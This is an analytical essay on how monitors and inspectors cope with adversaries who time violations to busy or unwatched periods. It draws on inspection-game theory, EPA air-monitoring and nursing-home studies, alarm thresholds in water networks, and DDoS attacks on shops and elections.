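Suppose a company has ten quiet days with 20 harmless alerts each, and one release day with 200. Its team can investigate 20 alerts a day. A harmful act raises an alert 90% of the time, and the team recognizes the harm if it investigates that alert.

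If the team handles each day's alerts the same day, it investigates all of them on a quiet day and one in ten on release day, so the detection probability is 90% on quiet days and 9% on release day. By the test for deterrence, a penalty worth a ninth of the reward is enough on a quiet day, but on release day the penalty has to be worth ten times the reward.

Over the eleven days the team can investigate 220 of the 400 alerts, or 55%. If it investigates a random 55% of each day's alerts, the detection probability is 0.55 × 90% = 49.5% every day. An adversary then gains nothing from knowing the release date, and a penalty slightly larger than the reward is enough to deter. The team also has to choose alerts at random within each day. If it investigated the first 110 alerts on release day, the adversary could wait until the afternoon, when the team would not investigate any more alerts.

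The even split does worse against an adversary who picks one of the eleven days at random. It catches 49.5% of harmful acts, while working day by day catches 83%. The two plans do equally well if there is a 50% chance that the adversary picks release day, so the even split is worth using only if the defender thinks the adversary probably knows the date and can wait for it.

Spreading the work also depends on each investigation adding about as much as the one before. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, cite a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour for an inspector who watches two parties. The inspector should divide effort between them if extra effort brings diminishing returns, but concentrate on one, chosen at random, if it brings increasing returns.

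Investigations can bring increasing returns when analysts have to connect several clues. Suppose a harmful act raises two alerts or none, and the team recognizes it only after investigating both. If the team investigates 55% of the alerts, it covers both about 30% of the time, but the detection probability is only 27% because the act sometimes raises no alerts. The team would do better to toss a coin, investigating all 200 release-day alerts and 20 from the quiet days on heads, and doing the reverse on tails. The detection probability is then about 45% on every day, provided the adversary doesn't learn how the coin landed.

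### When the backlog comes too late

The even split works only if the release comes first, because the team cannot investigate release-day alerts before release day. In that case, the team investigates 20 of those alerts on release day and nine more of them on each of the ten quiet days that follow, 110 in total. If the release falls on the sixth day, the best detection probability the team can guarantee from then until the end of the eleven days is 36%. If it falls on the last day, the figure is 9%, because the team can no longer use the spare time it had on the quiet days.

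Even with the release on the first day, the alerts from that day that the team investigates wait about four and a half days on average. This may be acceptable if the harm builds up slowly or is reversible. A fraudulent invoice that the company will pay in two weeks can wait in the queue. But if someone copies a customer database and sends it abroad within an hour, an analyst who recognizes the theft on day six can't recover the data.

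For harm of that kind, only investigations on the same day count:

| Plan | Quiet day | Release day |
|---|---|---|
| Each day's alerts on the same day | 90% | 9% |
| Even split, if late detection still helps | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Even split, if only same-day detection helps | 49.5% | 9% |

The even split then leaves release day as weak as before and weakens the quiet days. The company would have to investigate another 180 alerts on release day, postpone the most dangerous actions until the team has caught up, or find a way to produce fewer harmless alerts. Operators can also vary the threshold by the hour, which changes how many alerts they have to investigate.

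### Do false alarms matter?

*Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2011) examines how much false alarms should change an inspector's plans. It models a nuclear facility that receives two surprise inspections during a year and a full check at the end. The operator can begin an illegal activity at the start of the year or just after an inspection, and wants it to go unnoticed for as long as possible. Each inspection may miss the activity, or raise a false alarm when the operator is honest.

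If inspections are error-free, the two inspections should take place after four and eight months. False alarms make the best times earlier. An operator who delays the violation risks a false accusation while waiting, so starting at once becomes more attractive, and the inspector offsets this by coming sooner. The size of the shift depends on αf/d, where α is the probability of a false alarm, f is the operator's loss from one, and d is the operator's gain from a year of undetected violation. If α is 5%, f equals the gain from 73 days of violation, and inspections miss no violations, both inspections should take place about four days earlier.

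Avenhaus and Krieger assume that αf/d is very small and conclude that planners may ignore false alarms. But their numerical example uses a value of 0.1, with inspections that miss half of all violations. The inspections should then take place at about two and four and a half months, compared with three and six months without false alarms. So planners can ignore false alarms only when they are rare or do little harm.

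A larger problem is that the conclusion about nuclear inspections doesn't carry over to a monitor that raises alerts all day. In the nuclear model, a false alarm is equally likely at every inspection, and clearing one up doesn't use up a later inspection. Both assumptions fail on release day in the eleven-day example, when harmless alerts are ten times as common and each one the team investigates takes the place of another alert it could have investigated. The drop from 90% to 9% comes entirely from these false alarms.

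*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) models an inspector who may raise false alarms and who announces beforehand which observations will trigger an alarm. The other side then decides whether to violate and, if so, chooses the violation that the announced rule is least likely to catch. When only the final outcome matters, the inspector should accept just enough false alarms to make violating no better than complying.

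In the earlier numerical example, harmless activity scored 0 on average before the model upgrade and 1 after it, while the harmful act scored 4. If the penalty equals the reward and false alarms barely burden honest users, the monitor has to catch slightly more than half of harmful acts to deter them. A threshold just below 4 does that both before and after the upgrade. It flags about one in 30,000 pieces of harmless activity before the upgrade and about one in 740 afterwards, so the defender can keep the same deterrent only by investigating about 40 times as many false alarms.

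When early detection matters, Avenhaus and Okada replace these overall error rates with the average time before the monitor raises a false alarm and the average time a violation lasts before the monitor detects it. These averages suit irreversible harm better than a single detection probability, because a monitor that eventually catches every violation may still be too slow.

### When should inspections be predictable?

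An inspection in Dresher's game catches only a violation in progress, but an audit or a search through old logs can also reveal earlier ones. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle (2023) study inspections of this kind. An employer hires a worker for a project that ends in a breakthrough or a breakdown. Working makes a breakthrough more likely and a breakdown less likely. The employer fires the worker if an inspection reveals any past shirking. Ball and Knoepfle look for the cheapest inspection schedule that keeps the worker working throughout.

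If work mainly speeds up breakthroughs, as for an entrepreneur with outside investors, the employer should inspect at regular, known intervals. If work mainly prevents breakdowns, as for a guard at a nuclear plant, the employer should inspect at random, with an inspection equally likely at every moment.

A future inspection deters a worker from shirking only if the project is still running when it comes. An entrepreneur who shirks delays the breakthrough and will probably still be there on the inspection date, so a fixed date is a deterrent. A guard who shirks may cause a disaster, ending the project before a distant inspection date, so only the chance of an inspection soon will keep the guard alert.

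The choice between random and regular inspections can make a large difference to the cost. Suppose the project lasts six months on average if the worker works and a year if the worker shirks. Suppose also that without inspections, shirking would be worth twice as much to the worker as working, and that interest is negligible. Ball and Knoepfle's formula then implies that the best random schedule costs 50% more than the best regular one. If the two durations are swapped, the random schedule costs 17% less.

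These figures assume that inspections detect all past shirking. If shirking leaves evidence only some of the time, a second inspection soon after the first is mostly a waste of money. The best schedule for the guard then has a fixed break after each inspection. The next inspection may come at the exact moment the break ends, and after that the chance of one is constant. If inspections are poor enough, regular ones are best even for the guard.

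The result changes again if the worker can remove the evidence by behaving well shortly before an inspection. If good behavior removes it quickly enough, random inspections are best for the entrepreneur too. This is realistic, since Gandhi, Olenski and Shi found in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* that US nursing homes reduce their effort after an inspection and increase it as the next one approaches.

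The best schedule for reviewing a computer system's logs therefore depends largely on whether the logs survive. If an adversary can't alter them, a review on the first of every month may work well against slow misuse, even if everyone knows the date. If the adversary can delete them, or the system overwrites them after a week, the reviews have to be unpredictable. Neither schedule helps much against an adversary who needs only one act and doesn't mind being found out afterwards.

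### Assumptions that fail for real monitors

All these games rely on a penalty that the violator wants to avoid. A dishonest employee can lose a job or go to prison, but an attacker in a country that doesn't extradite may lose only their access. With no penalty, the inspector in Dresher's game should choose among the four periods with equal probability, and the violator succeeds 75% of the time. A wrong guess about the penalty does little harm. If the inspector plans for a penalty equal to the reward but there is none, the violator succeeds 80% of the time.

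Dresher's game also has a last period that both sides know about, and the backward calculation starts from it. A company has no such period, so an adversary who misses one release can wait for the next, as long as the opportunity remains. Von Stengel suggests replacing the fixed number of periods with a random number of suspicious events, which would be closer to what an analyst faces, but does not solve that game.

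The eleven-day example assumes that neither side controls the number of harmless alerts. But Dresher warns in the summary that a violator may tamper with the set of events the inspector samples from. An adversary who can set off 180 harmless alerts on a quiet day makes that day as noisy as a release day, which cuts the detection probability from 90% to 9% without waiting for a release. However, the company knows when it has scheduled a release, so 200 alerts on any other day are suspicious in themselves, and the team can start by finding out what caused them.

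## Polluters and nursing homes that know when they are watched

Dresher's violator keeps track of the inspector and acts when it is safe. It is hard to check whether real people do this, because a monitor records nothing while it is off. Researchers in the United States have instead studied the unwatched days using satellite data for air pollution, and payroll and death records for nursing homes.

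### Air monitors on a published calendar

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on fine particles in outdoor air, and state and local agencies run the monitors that check them. If a county exceeds a limit, its factories face stricter permits and the state can lose highway money. Many monitors collect particles on a filter that a technician must fetch, so the EPA lets some of them run only one day in six. The EPA estimated in 1993 that this cuts the yearly cost of a site from $41,000 to $21,000. For years the EPA posted the sampling dates on its website in advance.

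In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) compared the air on sampling days with the air on the five days between them. A NASA satellite passes over each site at about 10:30 every morning and measures how much sunlight the particles in the air block. Across 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013, its readings were 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was level across the five unmonitored days and dropped sharply on the sampling day.

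The gap was more than 7% when a county's particle level in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and almost zero when the air had recently been clean. If pollution is 7% higher on five days out of six, a monitor that samples only the sixth day gives an average about 5.5% too low. A county with a true average of 15.8 micrograms per cubic meter would then record 14.9 and meet the limit of 15 that applied at the time.

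A six-day cycle falls on every day of the week equally often, so weekday traffic can't explain the gap. Zou also looked for a gap where nobody had a reason to create one. There was none around sites that sample every day, or around more than 800 monitors for hazardous pollutants, which mostly follow the same six-day calendar but aren't used to enforce any limit. The most convincing check uses 490 sites that closed. The gap around them was about 2.1% while they operated and disappeared after they closed, although the six-day calendar continued.

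When a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on what had been sampling days and barely changed on other days. So polluters seem to have polluted less on sampling days without shifting that pollution to the days in between. An investigator who looked only at the unmonitored days would have found nothing unusual, because the anomaly was the lower pollution on sampling days.

Local governments know last month's readings, which factories seldom do, so Zou examined 6,232 public warnings that asked people to drive less or save energy because of bad air. Local agencies were about 10% more likely to issue a warning on a sampling day, which suggests that the sampling schedule influenced about 100 of them. Industry probably also helped lower pollution on sampling days. The counties with the largest gaps in pollution between sampling days and other days tended to have many makers of wood products,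 who often run below full capacity and can more easily move production from one day to another.

More frequent sampling seems to narrow the gap. At sites that sample one day in three, it was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, though Zou did find a gap at those sites that were far from any daily monitor.

### Monitors that stop before bad air

In September 2013, officials closed two of the three lanes to the George Washington Bridge from Fort Lee, New Jersey, as political revenge, causing five days of traffic jams. A particle monitor on the roof of a firehouse in nearby Jersey City had stopped recording three days before the closure. It stayed off for 13 days, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction.

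In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether the monitor tended to stop when its operators expected bad air, without trying to settle what happened that week. They used 21 pollution alerts that Jersey City issued between 2007 and 2014. Outside the weeks around an alert, the monitor delivered data on 88% of scheduled days. On the day of an alert and the day before, that rate was 28.6 percentage points lower, a drop of about 33%. Data were missing on about 17 of those 42 days, compared with the 5 or so that would have been normal.

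Mu and colleagues tested how easily chance could produce such a pattern by moving the 21 alerts to random dates and repeating the calculation 5,000 times. Only 1.4% of the random versions showed a change as large as the real one in the week around the alerts.

They then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors and flagged about 159 of them (11.7%). At the 5% significance level, about 68 monitors would fail by chance, so some of the 159 are probably false positives. But 60% of the flagged monitors are in 14 metropolitan areas. Around Phoenix, 23 of 86 failed, while Chicago and Philadelphia have many monitors and very few failures. Monitors in one area share the same alerts and often the same operator, so one harmless cause could make several fail at once. Stronger evidence is that monitors were 6.6 percentage points more likely to fail in counties that had broken an air quality limit, where operators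 have the most to gain.

Monitors also go down for ordinary reasons, such as broken instruments, contaminated filters, power failures, or too few staff to collect samples. A monitor that fails a routine accuracy check loses all its readings since the last check it passed. Some carbon monoxide monitors shut down for a whole season, and a few of these may have failed the test because their shutdown happened to begin near an alert.

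EPA officials gave Mu and colleagues another explanation: agencies take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare them for the coming pollution. The researchers reply that such maintenance made the monitors miss the peak. That is a good reason to change the practice, but it doesn't show that anyone meant to hide the pollution. The researchers also trained machine-learning models to predict missing days from the weather. None did better than guessing that no readings would be missing, so storms and heat are unlikely to be the cause.

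A gap in the data therefore deserves more suspicion when people expect trouble than on an ordinary day. In Jersey City, a gap was about 3.4 times as likely around an alert as at other times. An investigator could check whether the maintenance was scheduled before the forecast came out, and whether nearby monitors run by other agencies failed on the same days.

EPA rules make such gaps attractive because a monitor may typically miss up to 25% of its readings each quarter, and the EPA ignores the missing days when it calculates averages. Using readings from neighboring monitors, Mu and colleagues estimated that pollution exceeded 15 micrograms on about 23% of the days the flagged particle monitors missed. High pollution was more common on those days than on the days the monitors recorded. At the other monitors, estimated pollution was similar on missing and recorded days.

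The EPA is stricter with power plants in its Acid Rain Program. If a plant's sulfur dioxide data fall below 90% complete, the EPA fills the gaps with the highest value from the previous 720 hours. Switching off the monitor then makes the plant look worse, and plants deliver about 99.4% of their data. A company could treat its computer logs similarly by counting an hour without records as an hour of suspicious activity until someone explains it.

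### The Inspector General's comparison

The EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, repeated the comparison with newer data in *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), which covers 1,187 sites from 2014 to 2020. When sites were off, particle pollution was about 4% higher around those meant to run daily and about 9% higher around those that sample one day in three. The result for sites that sample one day in six was inconclusive. Zou found nearly the reverse, with a clear gap at one day in six and none at one day in three.

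Zou's estimates are more reliable than those of the Inspector General's office, which didn't adjust for season or weather or exclude wildfire smoke. The office also looked at whether a site was actually running, which mixes planned days off with breakdowns and deliberate shutdowns. Its pollution estimates combine satellite data with readings from ground monitors, so they aren't fully independent of the monitoring network they are supposed to check.

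The office's site-by-site results are more useful, because they show the direction of each difference. These are the sites where the air differed significantly between days on and days off:

| Planned schedule | Sites tested | Worse air while off | Worse air while on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent | 423 | 151 | 17 |
| Daily | 609 | 22 | 24 |

The differences go in the same direction in nine out of ten cases at intermittent sites, but at daily sites they go each way about equally often, as one would expect if nobody timed anything. This supports the idea that people respond to the calendar, but gives little support to the 4% figure for daily sites.

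The office says its results don't indicate malicious behavior at any specific site. The EPA replied that its own analyses didn't support the findings, but it didn't share those analyses with the office. The EPA still stopped posting the calendar in December 2024, and it promised a tool by the end of January 2026 to screen for suspicious sites.

Hiding the calendar will probably achieve little. State and local agencies still receive it, and Zou's evidence on public warnings suggests that local governments are among those exploiting it. Anyone else who learns one sampling date can work out later ones by counting forward three or six days at a time.

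Continuous monitors have no scheduled off days to exploit. They are also cheaper to run, at about $22,000 a year compared with $41,000 for a filter monitor, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General. The share of sites on an intermittent schedule fell from 58% in 2014 to 20% in 2023. But an agency can switch a continuous monitor off, and the EPA can check few of the explanations it gets. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's agency, the EPA examined about 20 data points. The Inspector General's office estimates that the agency submits 446,000 entries for fine particles alone over the three years such an audit covers.

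Live readings can also help a polluter. In 2017, Texas regulators gave a company data from their air monitors every five minutes. The company allegedly used the data to adjust its emissions and keep readings down at a nearby monitor. Oklahoma had given one of the company's plants similar access, and withdrew it after receiving the same kind of allegation.

### Inspections that come about once a year

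US nursing homes don't know the date of their next inspection, but they can guess roughly when it will be. Federal law requires a visit at least every 15 months, and 74% of inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. Another inspection is very unlikely for about the first 35 weeks.

Gandhi and colleagues used daily payroll records from 2017 to 2019 to measure what happens between inspections. They built a weekly index of each nursing home's effort, which mostly reflects staff hours per resident but also includes the use of antipsychotic drugs and physical restraints. They then compared each home with itself at different points in the inspection cycle, after removing changes that affected all homes in the same week.

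A nursing home's effort stays fairly high for about 20 weeks after an inspection, while inspectors may return to check that the home has fixed its problems. Effort is lowest in the middle of the cycle and climbs again as the next inspection becomes likely. The climb is small, roughly 0.1 to 0.15 standard deviations of a home's normal week-to-week variation.

Patient survival follows the same pattern. An increase in effort of one standard deviation goes with 5.4% lower mortality over four weeks, but the actual climb in effort is much smaller and corresponds to a drop of less than 1%. Survival chances predicted from patients' pre-admission records hardly changed over the cycle, which suggests that the pattern does not come from homes admitting healthier patients at certain times.

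Homes do not seem to receive tip-offs, which could also raise staffing before inspections. Staffing jumps on the day the inspectors arrive, with no increase in the days before, and homes inspected early tend to have more violations. The public data give only each inspection's end date. Anyone who treated that as the inspection date would see staffing rise a few days beforehand and might conclude that the home had been warned. Gandhi and colleagues avoided this mistake by obtaining the start dates through a freedom of information request.

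They also modeled other ways of scheduling the visits. They estimate that the threat of inspection under the current system saves 886 lives a year. The same number of inspections at completely unpredictable times would save another 92, about as many as a 10% increase in inspections would. Fixed dates that everyone knew would save 115 fewer. Homes increase their effort most in response to the first small risk of a visit, so a modest risk every week produces more effort overall than a high risk in a few weeks. But with unpredictable timing, some homes would go longer without a visit, leaving regulators with about 2.7% less information about quality. These figures come from a model, and inspectors haven't yet tried the unpredictable schedule.

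### From unwatched days to noisy ones

None of these cases involves noise. An air monitor records nothing on an unmonitored day, so it can't catch a polluter. During a software release, the monitor still records everything, and an adversary can only guess how many alerts the team will get through. The 1.6% and 7% gaps therefore can't be used to estimate how much a thief would gain by waiting for a bank's software release. They are closer to the effect of a night or holiday, but even then analysts can usually read the logs when they return, whereas air from an unmonitored day can't be sampled later.

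Much of the behavior is also legal. A factory that runs at full capacity on an unmonitored day may be within its permit, and a nursing home can often cut overtime without breaking a rule. People are probably more willing to do these things than to steal. The studies also average over thousands of small, repeated choices, so they are a poor guide to a single theft planned for months.

The link between timing and stakes is more likely to carry over to attackers. Unmonitored days were as common in clean months as in dirty ones, but the gap between them and monitored days appeared only when a county was in danger of breaking the limit. A small average effect among attackers could likewise hide careful timing by the few who have the most to gain from it.

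Defenders can also use a second observer. Suppose a company's network equipment keeps counting the data that leave a server while the server's own monitor is down for an upgrade. Over many upgrades, the company could check whether more data leave during those hours than at comparable times. But an upgrade also changes traffic for harmless reasons, whereas the EPA's calendar changed only who was watching. So the company would need a control like Zou's closed sites. It could compare upgrades it announced in advance with similar ones it kept secret, because an adversary can plan only for the announced ones.

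## Alarm thresholds during busy hours

Many operators temporarily mute some alerts when activity surges and alerts pile up, which helps an attacker who can wait for a surge. In the water-network model by Ghafouri and colleagues, the defender does best by making the monitor most sensitive at the busiest time of day and nearly muting it at night. Whether this works elsewhere depends mostly on how many extra false alarms the surge causes.

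### A water network with a daily peak

Pressure sensors in water pipes reveal leaks and bursts. An attacker who takes over the sensors can falsify their readings, damaging the network until someone notices. Ghafouri and colleagues assume that each hour's damage is proportional to that hour's demand for water.

Their monitor is a cumulative-sum detector, which adds up small deviations over time:

S(k) = max(0, S(k − 1) + z(k))

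Here z(k) is the distance between the readings in hour k and a network model's predictions, minus an allowance that makes z(k) negative on average when nothing is wrong. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds the threshold.

Suppose z is usually about −1 but rises to 2 during an attack. If S starts at zero, it reaches 2, 4, 6 and then 8 in the first four hours of the attack. A threshold of 3 gives an alarm in the second hour, and a threshold of 7 gives one in the fourth. But a single faulty reading with a z of 5 sets off a false alarm if the threshold is 3, and not if it is 7. Lowering the threshold therefore shortens the detection delay but adds false alarms.

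The defender's loss over a day combines the two costs:

L = C × FP × T + D(a) + D(a + 1) + … + D(a + δ)

C is the cost of investigating a false alarm, FP is the chance of a false alarm in any hour, and T is the number of hours, here 24. D(k) is the damage in hour k, a is the hour when the attack starts, and δ is the detection delay in hours. The attacker knows the threshold and chooses the starting hour that causes the most damage, and the defender plans for that choice.

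If the threshold stays the same all day, a computer can try every possible delay against every starting hour. If it can change from hour to hour, there are too many schedules to try them all. The algorithm instead sets a cap on damage and works backward from the last hour to find the schedule that adds the least loss while keeping every attack within the cap. It repeats this for every possible cap and picks the schedule with the lowest total loss.

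### What the defender gains by varying the threshold

With a false alarm cost of 8 and a single threshold, the best detection delay is six hours. The attacker strikes at hour 9 and does 99 units of damage. If the defender can change the threshold at a cost of 10 per change, the best schedule has a delay of 23 hours until hour 11, one hour from hour 12 to hour 15, and three hours for most of the rest of the day. The attacker's best choice is then to strike at hour 13, doing 39 units of damage.

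Ghafouri and colleagues report the damage and the total loss. The other figures below come from subtraction and assume the two threshold changes this schedule implies.

| | One threshold all day | Threshold varies by hour |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from the best-timed attack | 99 | 39 |
| Cost of false alarms | 82.86 | 79.88 |
| Cost of changing the threshold | 0 | 20 |
| Total loss | 181.86 | 138.88 |

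Both plans produce about ten false alarms a day. The defender gains by having almost all of them in the hours when an undetected attack would do serious damage.

A delay of 23 hours nearly mutes the alarm, but an attack that starts at night is detected sooner. Under the model's assumption that the attacker continues until caught, evidence builds up in S for hours before the threshold drops at hour 12, and the alarm sounds then. This doesn't protect against an attacker who needs only ten minutes at 3 a.m.

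The reported damage of 39 is probably too low. Unless demand fluctuates sharply in the early afternoon, the other published figures imply about 40 units of damage or more in hours 9 to 12 alone, and an attack that starts at hour 1 would last through all of those hours. The real saving may therefore be less than 43. It can't be negative, because the defender can always keep one threshold all day. In this example, that becomes the best choice once each change costs 45 or more.

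The attacker in this model also can't avoid detection forever. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş et al., 2021) studies an attacker who can, by falsifying the readings just enough to keep the detector's score below the threshold. The defender switches randomly between several thresholds, and the attacker knows the possible thresholds but not which one is in use.

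Suppose an attack that stays below the high threshold gains the attacker 10, one that stays below the low threshold gains 4, and a detected attack gains nothing. If the low threshold is in force slightly more than 60% of the time, the attacker gains more on average from the smaller attack. The defender can therefore discourage the larger attack while facing the low threshold's false alarms only part of the time.

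### When false alarms also rise at the peak

In the water model, a given threshold produces as many false alarms at the peak as at 3 a.m., although the damage changes with the hour. Ghafouri and colleagues took the false alarm curve from earlier research on industrial control systems. On many real systems, a busy hour also raises the baseline or makes activity more erratic, so the extra sensitivity causes more false alarms than it would at a quiet hour.

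Suppose a day has four busy hours, when an attack does 30 units of damage an hour, and 20 quiet hours, when it does 10. A sensitive alarm setting detects an attack after one hour and raises a false alarm every two hours on average. A relaxed setting takes three hours to detect an attack and raises a false alarm every ten hours on average. Each false alarm counts as 8 units of damage.

The operator uses the relaxed setting in quiet hours and has to choose what to do in the busy ones. Muting lets an attack run for all four busy hours, until the alerts come back on. Ignoring attacks that straddle the two periods, the total losses are:

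| False alarms in busy hours | Sensitive | Relaxed | Muted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in quiet hours | 62 | 109 | 136 |
| 5 times as many | 126 | 122 | 136 |
| 10 times as many | 206 | 138 | 136 |

The sensitive setting is best until false alarms rise to about 4.7 times their usual rate. The relaxed setting is best from there to about 9.4 times, and beyond that muting is best. If attacks in busy hours did twice as much damage, the sensitive setting would stay best up to 9.4 times. So muting can be the right choice only when false alarms rise to many times their usual rate and an attack the operator might miss would do fairly little damage.

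The example assigns every false alarm a penalty of 8, which is too low for a team that is already fully occupied. The sensitive setting is therefore worse for such a team than it appears in the table.

A measurement that the surge doesn't disturb would help more than any choice of threshold. In the bottom row, it would bring false alarms back to their usual rate and cut the lowest achievable loss from 136 to 62. Researchers have looked for such measurements on websites, where a surge of visitors can closely resemble an attack.

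### How a crowd differs from a flood

A denial-of-service attack floods a website with requests so that real visitors can't get through. In a distributed attack, or DDoS, the requests come from many devices, usually ones the attacker has hijacked. A popular event can overload a site in the same way, which engineers call a flash crowd.

*Flash Crowds and Denial of Service Attacks* (Jung, Krishnamurthy and Rabinovich, 2002) compares server logs from flash crowds, which are sudden surges of legitimate visitors, with logs from attacks. One crowd visited a site that let viewers play along with a television show, and the other followed the results of Chile's 1999 presidential election. The attacks were requests from computers infected with Code Red, a worm that disabled web servers, and attempts to guess passwords.

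| | Crowds | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sources | Rises in step with the traffic | A few very active sources, or many new ones |
| Requests per source | Fall, because the site slows down | Stay steady |
| Pages requested | Thousands, with a few favorites | Usually one to three |
| Networks that had visited before | 43% and 83% | 0% to 14% (Code Red only) |

The last row depends on grouping visitors by network. Few individual addresses had visited before in either case, but a crowd comes largely from big internet providers with some customers who already use the site, while hijacked computers are scattered across networks that mostly have no connection with the site.

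The speed of the surge was a less useful sign. Traffic to the television site climbed over about 15 minutes, but traffic to the Chilean site went from normal to half its peak in roughly 40 seconds.

Jung and colleagues suggest that an overloaded server use two of these signs, previous visits from the same network and requests per source, to decide which requests to drop. The server has to drop some requests anyway, so mistakes would do less harm than on a normal day, but they would still be common. Dropping every request from a new network would have shut out 57% of the networks in the television crowd, and small networks would have been affected most.

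These findings come from only two crowds and from attackers who weren't trying to imitate a crowd. Code Red sent its requests to spread itself, so there was no reason to vary them or to choose plausible sources.

### How attackers imitate a crowd

An attacker can make each of these signs harder to spot. Spreading the flood over more devices lowers the number of requests per source, and a script can request the pages that people usually visit. Many bots also pose as ordinary browsers such as Chrome or Safari. Akamai's *Securing the Agentic Storefront* (2026) reports that defenders often catch these bots because they copy some details of a browser and get others wrong.

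To defeat the network test, an attacker needs devices in the same places as the real visitors. In the weeks before Moldova's parliamentary election of 28 September 2025, attackers hijacked home internet routers inside the country, tens of thousands or more according to Smith's *Engineering Doubt* (2026). Traffic from those routers would come from the same networks that voters use to look up results, so blocking it could cut off the voters too.

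The defenders dealt with much of this before election day. The routers belonged to the telephone company Moldtelecom, which could update them all at once without asking its customers. Several outside companies also filtered traffic during the vote, and the election commission's systems stayed up. It isn't public how much of the attack came from homes in Moldova, so we know that attackers prepared this disguise but not how well it would have worked.

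Imitating a real crowd also gets harder as the flood grows. In the television crowd, each source sent about 2.7 requests a minute. Cloudflare's *Helping protect the 2025 Moldova elections* (2025) reports a peak of 324,333 malicious requests a second against the election commission. At the television crowd's rate, that would take about 7 million devices, more than Moldova's population. Modern pages need more requests per visit, but even at ten times that rate the attacker would need over 700,000 devices. An attacker with fewer has to send a smaller flood or make each device send requests faster than a person would.

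An attacker may need a smaller flood to overwhelm a site that is already busy. Suppose a shop's servers can handle 1,000 requests a second. On a normal day, when customers send 200 requests a second, the attacker has to add 800 to reach that limit, and four-fifths of the traffic is malicious. During a sale, when customers send 900, the attacker has to add only 100, one-eighth as many, and is harder to pick out because only a tenth of the traffic is malicious. Spare capacity removes most of this advantage. If the servers can handle 5,000 requests a second, the attacker needs 4,800 on a normal day and 4,100 during the sale.

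Bots that test stolen passwords or copy prices don't need to overload anything, so they can keep their traffic low and hide among legitimate users much more easily than a flood attack can.

### Do attackers wait for sales?

Measurements from the 2025 shopping season disagree, partly because they count different things. In *DDoS in November*, King and Mayron (2025) studied floods against online shops that use Fastly, a company that delivers and protects web traffic. Attack volume between Thanksgiving and the following Monday was about the same as in the rest of November. It peaked on the Sunday, not on Black Friday or Cyber Monday. They suggest that attackers may have expected shops to be too well prepared on those two days, but they had no data from earlier years for comparison.

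In Akamai's figures for all of 2025, floods against retailers, hotels and travel companies were fairly steady, with spikes in the last quarter that coincided with holiday shopping. This is compatible with Fastly's result, since attacks can be more common across a season without clustering on its busiest days.

Imperva's *Black Friday 2025 in Review* (2025) covers bots more broadly and concludes that attackers hide among shoppers. Bot attacks on retailers were 50% above the November average, but overall retail traffic was 37% above it, so attacks per unit of traffic rose by only about 9%. Sales give attackers more to steal, including discounts, scarce stock and newly active customer accounts, which could easily explain a rise of that size even if attackers weren't trying to hide.

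Radware's *When Bad Bots Nearly Outnumber Human Shoppers* (2026) reports that malicious bots made up 43% of traffic to the shops it protects over the same long weekend, up from 31% a year earlier. Without a comparable figure from an ordinary week, this increase doesn't show that attackers chose the weekend.

Akamai's daily counts suggest that attackers do not time their activity for thinly staffed periods. Bot activity against commerce fell on most weekends in the second half of 2025 and reached its lowest point on 25 December. But the counts include search engines and other harmless bots, so they would not reveal a small group of attackers who preferred Christmas Day.

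All four companies sell protection against these attacks, and they count the requests their own products flag, so their counts would miss a bot that passed for a shopper. If bots pass for shoppers more easily during sales, the figures understate attacks then, and Fastly's flat line doesn't rule this out. An injection test, which sends known bot traffic through a shop's filter on an ordinary day and on a sale day, would be better evidence.

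### Elections

The timing is much clearer for elections. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, blocked 898 million malicious requests to Moldova's election commission over about twelve and a half hours on polling day. The requests came in 11 waves and averaged about 20,000 a second, one-sixteenth of the peak rate. The largest wave came two and a half hours before the polls closed, and others followed while officials were publishing results.

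Some of this traffic imitated voters. *Moldova's election infrastructure targeted in mass cyberattacks during consequential parliamentary elections* cites Moldova's cybersecurity service, which described an attack that came from several countries at once and included more than 16 million sessions designed to look real.

The United States saw a similar surge in 2024. Cloudflare's *Exploring Internet traffic shifts and cyber attacks during the 2024 US election* (2024) reports over 6 billion malicious requests to political and election sites in the first six days of November, more than in September and October together. The daily rate was therefore at least ten times the average for those two months. The attacks caused no significant disruption.

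These attackers probably chose election day because the stakes were high, not because an attack would be harder to notice. Moldova votes on paper and counts by hand, but poll workers check voters' identities online and the public follows turnout and results on the commission's website. According to Smith, the attackers wanted to disrupt those systems so that the failures would look like fraud. The same attack a week later would have achieved little. The attacker in the water model likewise strikes when damage is highest, even though a false alarm is no more likely then.

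The 2026 figures are harder to interpret. Cloudflare (2026) reports that Turkey became the third most attacked country in the second quarter, before a NATO summit in Ankara. Israel rose seven places in the third quarter, with sustained attacks in mid-September, ahead of elections and the Jewish new year. But a country can climb a ranking because attacks elsewhere fall, and hostile cyber activity against Israel surged throughout the year.

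### Settings for the busy day

Muting the alerts that go to people may do little harm during floods, because most attacks end before anyone can respond. Cloudflare (2026) found that 96% of network-layer attacks, which try to clog a site's connection, lasted less than ten minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The setting on the automatic filter matters more, because the filter turns away customers if it is too sensitive and lets the site go down if it is too relaxed.

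Akamai describes a group that sometimes combines a crude, high-volume flood with a more precise attack on services such as checkout, partly to distract the security team. An operator who mutes every alert during the flood might miss the second attack. Muting only the alerts about traffic volume would be safer, since those about logins, payments and data leaving the servers would stay on.

Retailers have to make these choices early. Many freeze system changes before a big sale to avoid breaking anything, and Akamai notes that the freeze includes security. In the water model's terms, the freeze makes a threshold very hard to change on the day when the right threshold is most likely to differ from the usual one. A retailer can avoid this by scheduling the sale-day settings before the freeze, testing them against simulated surges, and deciding in advance who may override them.

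## Ransomware outside working hours

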